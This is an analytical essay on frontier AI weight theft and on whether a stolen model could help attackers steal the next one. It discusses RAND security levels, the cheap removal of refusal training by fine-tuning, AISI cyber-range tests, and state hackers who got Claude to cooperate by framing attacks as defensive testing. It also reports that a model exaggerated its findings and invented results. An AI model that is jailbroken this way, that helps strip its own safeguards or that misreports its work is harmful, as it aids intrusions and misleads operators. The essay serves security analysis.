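# Stolen AI Models and the Risk of Repeat Theft from the Labs That Built Them

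## Why one model theft might lead to another

A frontier AI model matches or beats the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, spend very large sums training these models and sell access to them over the internet, while keeping the models themselves on servers the companies control or rent. The newest frontier models are also powerful hacking tools that can search software for flaws and carry out long stretches of a break-in with little human direction. A thief may therefore be able to use a stolen model to hack the company that built it, or a firm that company depends on, and steal the next model too.

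That worry rests on four premises:

1. An attacker can steal a frontier model.
2. The stolen copy hacks better than anything else the attacker could use.
3. That advantage helps against the lab that built the model, or against the lab's suppliers.
4. The advantage lasts until the lab has a later generation worth stealing.

A *generation* is one of a lab's successive leading models, each more capable than the last. A *supplier* is any outside firm whose compromise could expose the lab, such as a cloud host or a data-labelling contractor. The attacker's *best alternative* is the most capable hacking model or team it could use without the theft, and the *window of advantage* is the period when the stolen copy is better than the best alternative.

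All four premises have to hold. If the attacker already has an equally good model, the stolen one is redundant. If the stolen copy is out of date by the time the next model exists, it won't help the attacker steal that model. The evidence that theft is possible at all (premise 1) comes first, and later sections examine premises 2 to 4.

Together the premises support a claim about a difference between two probabilities, the compounding effect, or d:

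d = P(attacker steals the next generation, if it holds the previous one) − P(attacker steals the next generation, if it does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service has a 30% chance of stealing a lab's next model without a copy of the current one, and a 40% chance with a copy. Then d, the difference the copy makes, is 10 percentage points. It can also be negative, for instance if the lab notices the first theft and tightens its defences enough to outweigh the help the thief gets from the copy. Two thefts in a row would not prove that d is positive, because a skilled thief could steal twice from a badly defended lab without any help from the first stolen model.

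### What a thief takes

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text and practice tasks, and the resulting file, which can be terabytes in size, contains everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work, lists only two other things a thief would need to use stolen weights, which are computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights). RAND's researchers thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees have to know, and added that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. They estimated that computing power would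 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), when training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Those figures are old, and a long hacking campaign with a 2026 model would use a great many tokens and a lot of scarce chips, but the thief would still avoid the cost of training, which is the most expensive step.

People can misuse a model without stealing it, usually by opening an account. They are then subject to the lab's safeguards, which include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hacking operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that relied on the company's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in every case. It found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards.

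A stolen copy runs on hardware the attacker controls, so the lab can't ban the attacker's account or read logs of how the model is used. The lab's filters and monitoring run on its own servers and aren't included in the copy. Refusal training is included because it is part of the weights, but the attacker can remove it with further training.

The difference between two of Anthropic's models lies outside their weights. Anthropic's pre-release tests found that Claude Mythos 5 was a large step up in offensive hacking ability, and the company limited access to invited organisations. Claude Fable 5, which it sold more widely, has identical weights but more blocking filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

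Stolen access is also less serious than stolen weights, because a lab can revoke access but can't disable a copy of the weights on someone else's disk. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company had withheld from general release. According to ai.rud.is, they had access to the model for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the lab's model to produce an imitation.

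The thief does not get the lab's next improvement. The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while the lab and everyone else keep improving their models, so the argument that one theft might lead to another depends on a premise about time.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How easily an attacker can steal a model depends on who the attacker is. RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff at the frontier labs, and sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a lab needs against the attacker class with the same number.

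| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One broadly capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
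| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes mark points on a continuum, and each can do everything the classes below it can. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND also listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and judged eight of them likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for one or both of the upper two.

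The budgets probably make state operations look more expensive than they are. A state that has spent years building up tools, access and a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) can reuse them, so its next operation costs far less than the same operation would cost a newcomer. RAND cited a remark by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These resources also matter for premise 2, because they are part of a state's best alternative before it has stolen anything.

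The scores behind the levels are rough estimates of the middle of expert opinion, not strict measurements. RAND found that the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain for the attackers most able to steal a frontier model.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places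 both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks.

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, since an outside assessor cannot see most of the controls that separate a strong SL3 from a weak one, and could err in either direction. The objection is much weaker against the main finding, because Anthropic had already conceded the part about states.

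Anthropic made the concession in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Its protections for weights follow its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the appendix on weight security, Anthropic designed those protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together new zero-days, "out of scope", and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar. Faisal reports that Anthropic also said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that it was investing heavily to improve it.

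The public evidence is thinner for OpenAI, whose rating rests on the newspaper's two unnamed sources, on Rosen, and on Anthropic's remark about the whole industry. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers some state attackers, so "state attackers are out of scope" is a little too broad as a summary of the company's position. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines ASL-3. In that policy, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against, among others, state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", but not against a state that targets Anthropic and develops new techniques to do so. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised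 insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND counts insiders among its OC3 attackers, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, which fits a rating of "at or just below".

The policy also justified leaving out states that target the company on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This comes close to denying premise 2 for these attackers. It may have been a fair guess about the models of early 2025, but Mythos 5 is much better at hacking, so the guess needs to be checked again.

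The argument that one theft could lead to another requires an attacker strong enough to steal the first model but weak enough to need its help stealing the second. The attackers most likely to get past SL3 are well-funded states, which already employ some of the best hackers in the world, so a stolen model would have to be very good to add much. A criminal gang would gain far more from one, but the labs' defences are meant to stop gangs. A capable state might still fit the argument if the model finds flaws much faster than the state's own staff can, and so might a middling state that got its first copy through an insider.

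A thief could steal models that no customer has used. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff make heavy use of an unreleased model for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. The size of Model 2's lead is debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that it led by only 1.5 points on a general capability index, and equated this to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thought its theft would be "extremely bad" and considered ASL-3 precautions inadequate for it.

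The size of the weights does help the defender, because terabytes are slow to move and easier to notice than a stolen password. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve any access to weights. Ai.rud.is lists eight more controls, including hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and blacked out those caveats in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work together. The labs also cannot keep the weights offline, because paying customers need the model running at all hours.

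Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. It also thinks stealing weights is becoming more attractive as labs verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known, publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of an early customer.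 In both cases the source was someone with legitimate access to a copy, so the leaks are little evidence of whether an outsider can break into a lab.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that held a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it secret. RAND's researchers noted that most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody can therefore count how often a second weight theft has followed a first. Evidence that one theft helps with another has to come from tests of what the models can do, and from older thefts of other things that helped the thief steal again.

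## What a stolen copy can do in an attacker's hands

To hack with stolen weights, an attacker must run them. That requires chips, serving software (the program that loads the weights onto the chips and passes text in and out), an agent program that lets the model operate a computer, and people to direct the work. None of these comes with the weights, but an attacker able to steal a frontier model could probably get all four, and only the chips are scarce.

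### Chips, software and people

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, so this estimate of the hardware needed to run a stolen copy uses the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 H100s. The chips also have to hold the text the model is working on, which makes 64 chips a reasonable guess for one running copy. A thief with newer chips, which have more memory, would need fewer.

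Any state with an AI industry has far more than 64 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with as much memory as the H100. At 64 chips per copy, that cluster could run 32 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A government that commandeered 100,000 such chips could run about 1,500.

China is much better placed than most countries to run many copies of a stolen model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and in practice those are the United States and China. But almost any government, and some criminals, could run a single copy. RAND assumes a cybercrime syndicate has $1 million for a whole operation. At the low price of $2 an hour per chip, that would rent 64 H100s for more than ten months. The stolen model would then be on a cloud company's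 machines, where the company or the police might find it.

The lab's software for running the model is separate from the weights, and a thief might not get it. Free programs do the same job for open-weight models, and engineers could adapt one once they knew the stolen model's architecture. Companies that run large models employ people who do this routinely. The adapted program may still be slower and more expensive to run than the lab's version, and the time spent adapting it shortens the period when the stolen model gives the thief an advantage.

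The agent program turns the model's text into commands, returns the results to the model, and stores notes so that the model doesn't lose track of a long task. A thief loses little by not having the lab's own agent program. Serious attackers used to have to build their own, but Anthropic's September 2026 threat report found that free hacking frameworks now reproduce much of what a state-sponsored group had built for itself a year earlier, and that several of the groups Anthropic caught were using them.

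Attackers still need people, but not many. In the operations Anthropic investigated, humans chose the targets, reviewed what the model had stolen and decided what to do with it, while the model did most of the work in between. One espionage group included two undergraduates. People who know which information is worth stealing and how to keep an operation secret are still hard to find, but intelligence services already employ them.

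### How the safeguards fall away

The lab's filters, monitoring and account bans don't restrict a thief who runs a stolen copy. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that such protections can't reliably carry over to open-weight models either.

Some of the newer safeguards depend on the lab knowing who the user is. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users of GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading 2026 models. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of hacking requests when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. A stolen copy would keep that training, but it would refuse those additional requests only if someone flagged the user, which a thief would have no reason to do.

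Ordinary refusal training is in the weights too, and it has improved. OpenAI tested its models on prompts designed to trick them into helping with forbidden hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. But the test covers only what a user can do by typing, and a thief can retrain the model. Removing most refusals takes far less computation than the original training, because the retraining only has to change when the model uses its existing abilities, not teach it new ones.

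In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the refusal training of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, using one chip and less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests and did about as well as before on tests of general ability. It was a small fraction of the size of a 2026 frontier model, and its refusal training was cruder. Doing the same to a current model would cost more, though outsiders can't measure how much without the weights. The cost would have to be many thousands of times higher to deter a state.

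A thief might not need to retrain the model. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI keeps a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for a small group of approved security users. If that version has its own weights, they would be more useful to a thief than the standard model's.

### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models, has tested what these models can do with their safeguards off. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help.

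The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

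The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later a newer version of the same model completed both ranges.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody planted a way into the network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models took over the network in every run they completed.

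| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
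| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed theories about where the network might be weak, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

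The two results are not on the same scale, and AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but models have clearly improved. In April, the best model tested beat a weak network with a planted flaw less than a third of the time. By November, two models were reliably beating a hardened network with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than the Astra models, never beat the hardened network, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different prompting.

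The test was easier than a real attack, partly because Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. This matters for theft from a lab because the median run took 15 hours, which would give a competent team plenty of time to react. AISI's earlier ranges were even easier. AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

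AISI created the other condition by accident when it set up the network incorrectly and gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but as Thesis9 explains, they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. This flaw matters less than the other one when the attacker is a state, because states can get a first foothold in other ways, including bribery and stolen passwords. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

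Other features of the test could have helped or hindered the models. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users, so there were fewer ways to break in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which an attacker's copy would have. All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were against the same network. A model with a true success rate of 80% would also have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

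AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect public use, because AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This greatly limits what the results show about the risk from ordinary customers, but it is the right way to test the risk from theft, because a thief would disable the safeguards too.

The $168 also gives a rough idea of how many attacks a stolen copy could run at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about $11 worth of the model per hour, and renting the 64 chips assumed above would cost $128 an hour. If the model is about the size of Kimi K3, and OpenAI's prices at least cover its computing costs, one copy could run about a dozen such attacks, and DeepSeek's 2024 cluster could run nearly 400. Both assumptions are shaky, so these estimates could be several times too high or too low. Even so, a shortage of chips is unlikely to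 stop a state from attacking one lab. It would matter more if the state wanted to search every supplier's software for flaws at the same time.

GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests on real products than in Zero Energy, where it never failed a completed run. The security firm Irregular gave it and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, in which a model looks for zero-days in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top tier, Elite. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed most of the time above the easy level, but an attacker can tolerate that if attempts are cheap and go unnoticed, since one good flaw may be enough.

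### State hackers using a lab's own service

State-linked hackers have already used frontier models for espionage without stealing them. They used the lab's public service, so the lab was able to watch them.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model's output also exaggerated its findings and included some invented results, so people had to check it.

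Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two espionage groups that had got further. One was Russian-speaking, and Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, but this group's AI agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware and rebuilt the malware whenever one did.

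The other group was Chinese-speaking and targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies. It had Claude look for zero-days around the clock, even while the operators were away. One effort, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product of the kind companies install to detect intruders, and the group confirmed them in its own laboratory. Claude did this work on Anthropic's servers, but a spy service with a stolen model would want the same sort of work done.

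Both groups did this with weaker models than Mythos. It is hard to say how much better they would have done with a stolen Mythos 5, but the Zero Energy results suggest that a model one step ahead can always succeed where the weaker model never did.

By watching the groups, Anthropic could list their targets, see how they organised their agents, and follow their search for flaws as it happened. It also knew that one member of the Chinese-speaking group was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic disrupted both operations, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

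However, the disruption came only after the Russian-speaking group had taken the identity records and hundreds of gigabytes of other data. Attackers can also get around bans by stealing access from paying customers. One criminal group used a victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, hiding the traffic among that of the keys' real owners. Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and a more careful group may have stayed hidden. Because the public service's safeguards are imperfect, a stolen copy gives attackers less of an added advantage than it would if monitoring were perfect.

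A stolen copy is still a large improvement over access sold by a lab. With one, the Chinese-speaking group could have gone on collecting zero-days for as long as it had working chips, and no lab would have known which products were affected or whom to warn. The operators would not have needed to deceive the model about the purpose of the work. They could also have used a stronger model than labs were willing to sell them, if they had managed to steal one.

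Victims could still detect the attacks. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, which used hotel wifi to reach the phones and laptops of particular guests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to spot. Attacks by later models may be harder to spot, particularly if attackers copy the Russian-speaking group and have the models test their tools against security products first. But a lab that hadn't noticed the original theft would have no particular reason to suspect that its own model was behind the attacks.

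## What the thief could not have had otherwise

The thief's gain is the difference in hacking capability between the stolen copy and the best alternative available without stealing. Even an excellent hacking tool would add little if the thief could have got something nearly as good another way.

An attacker has four main alternatives:

- an open-weight model
- a model that someone trained on the outputs of a lab's model
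- an account with the lab, or access bought from someone who has one
- its own models and human hackers

A criminal gang can download an open-weight model or buy resold access. A leading state can use all four alternatives and combine them, so the same theft usually adds less to the state's capabilities than to the gang's.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can get an open-weight model and, as with a stolen copy, run it where no lab can monitor it. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a gap of only about three months in December.

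Epoch's figure comes from an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working way to take advantage of a known flaw). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

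Raschka used an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days since that closed model became available. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, the closed model was Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Neither model had changed, but the figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

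The two estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, much less than its figure for hacking. The difference is probably due to Mythos Preview, which Epoch estimated was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking scores. But open-weight models do not always lag more at hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model on hacking.

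Epoch published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the hacking gap may have narrowed since. But estimates that rely on public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones.

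A third estimate falls between the other two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

A thief would want to know how long a particular stolen model will stay ahead of every open-weight model. On Epoch's scores, GPT-5.4 stayed ahead for about five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were still ahead in October, about six months after they appeared. A lead of 6.5 months is therefore a reasonable guess, but a strong new open-weight model could cut it short without much warning. GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model, and further training alone more than doubled the scores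 on exploitation tests.

### Where open-weight models still fall short

The lag is small for finding flaws but large for exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws in real software, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits. The CyberGym win means little, because Epoch already suspected in June that the best models were scoring about as high as the test allows. Still, other evidence suggests that finding flaws no longer takes a frontier model. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited free software that AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

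Exploiting flaws is much harder for open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious outcome is for a model to run its own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never did and the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the strongest closed models in six or seven. AISI's own study found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. AISI considers the evidence on long attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

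A stolen copy would therefore help most with completing a break-in. The lead might also matter more than its length in months suggests, since only a few months separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models that beat AISI's hardest network.

But the free alternative is already dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the model, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards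 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress how weak they are, but the safeguards matter little here because anyone with the weights can remove them.

### Imitation models

In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, which means training their own models on a rival's outputs. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

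If the agencies are right, distillation is one reason open-weight models trail by months and not years. Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models, so distillation mainly improves the alternative everybody can download rather than giving attackers a separate one.

It is less clear how much hacking skill a model gains by imitating another. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had only about five weeks to collect the data and train on it. Kimi K3 still failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 targets. That isn't surprising if the data came from ordinary accounts, because Fable 5's filters block much of the hacking help that an imitator would need to copy.

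However, an imitator can improve on what it copies. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* tested GLM-5.1, which some people allege Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten private hacking scenarios and found that it did better than Opus 4.6. According to Axios, Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 practice at hacking tasks during training, which a company can do without anyone else's model.

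A thief could train its own models much more effectively than a distiller can, because it could question the stolen copy without limits or safeguards and train on the answers. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that Chinese developers could transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models this way. Some of the benefit could then outlast the window of advantage, because the thief's own models would be better.

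### Public and resold access

An attacker can also pay to use the lab's model. The American agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", services that forward requests to American models and help users get round geographic restrictions and hide their identities. For ordinary work, paid access is almost as good as having the weights.

Customer access to Fable 5 is much worse for hacking, because the lab's filters keep customers from using the full hacking ability in the model's weights. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and more skilled attackers may do better, but the result fits the company's finding that the hackers it caught were using its weaker models. An attacker choosing between a heavily filtered frontier model and an unfiltered one six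 months older may well prefer the older one.

Paying customers can also lose access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A thief with a copy of the weights would still have been able to use the models.

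### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage at most until open-weight models catch up, and preparation uses up part of that time. Suppose a thief steals a model on its release day, when it is 6.5 months ahead of the best open-weight model. If the thief needs a month to get the copy working and three more to mount a new operation with it, that leaves 2.5 months in which the operation benefits from a model the thief could not have got elsewhere.

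The one-month and three-month figures are guesses. A state could plan the operation before the copy arrived and lose only the one month, leaving 5.5 months. The operation could also take much longer. RAND assumed a year for its second-strongest class of attackers, and the lead would be gone by then. But AI models are making parts of an attack faster, so RAND's 2024 figure is probably too long for 2026.

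Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April. A thief who took it that day and needed four months to prepare would have been ready on 7 August, the same month that Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, the thief would have had a few weeks at most before others had an equal model. On Epoch's scores, GLM-5.3 had still not caught up by October, so the window would have lasted at least two months. Even in hindsight, the length of the window depends on how close an alternative has to be to count as equal.

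The lab must also have a new model to steal before the window closes. At the current pace, even a 2.5-month window would probably include one, since Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. The new model might not be a big improvement, though. Epoch considered Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

The copy gives the attacker unusual help only until open-weight models catch up, but the attacker doesn't have to finish the second theft by then. If the copy helps the attacker plant a hidden way into a supplier's network, that access may still work afterward.

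### Models stolen before release

All these estimates count from the date a lab makes a model available. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who steals a model before release also gains that extra time, during which competitors can't distil the model because they don't have access to it.

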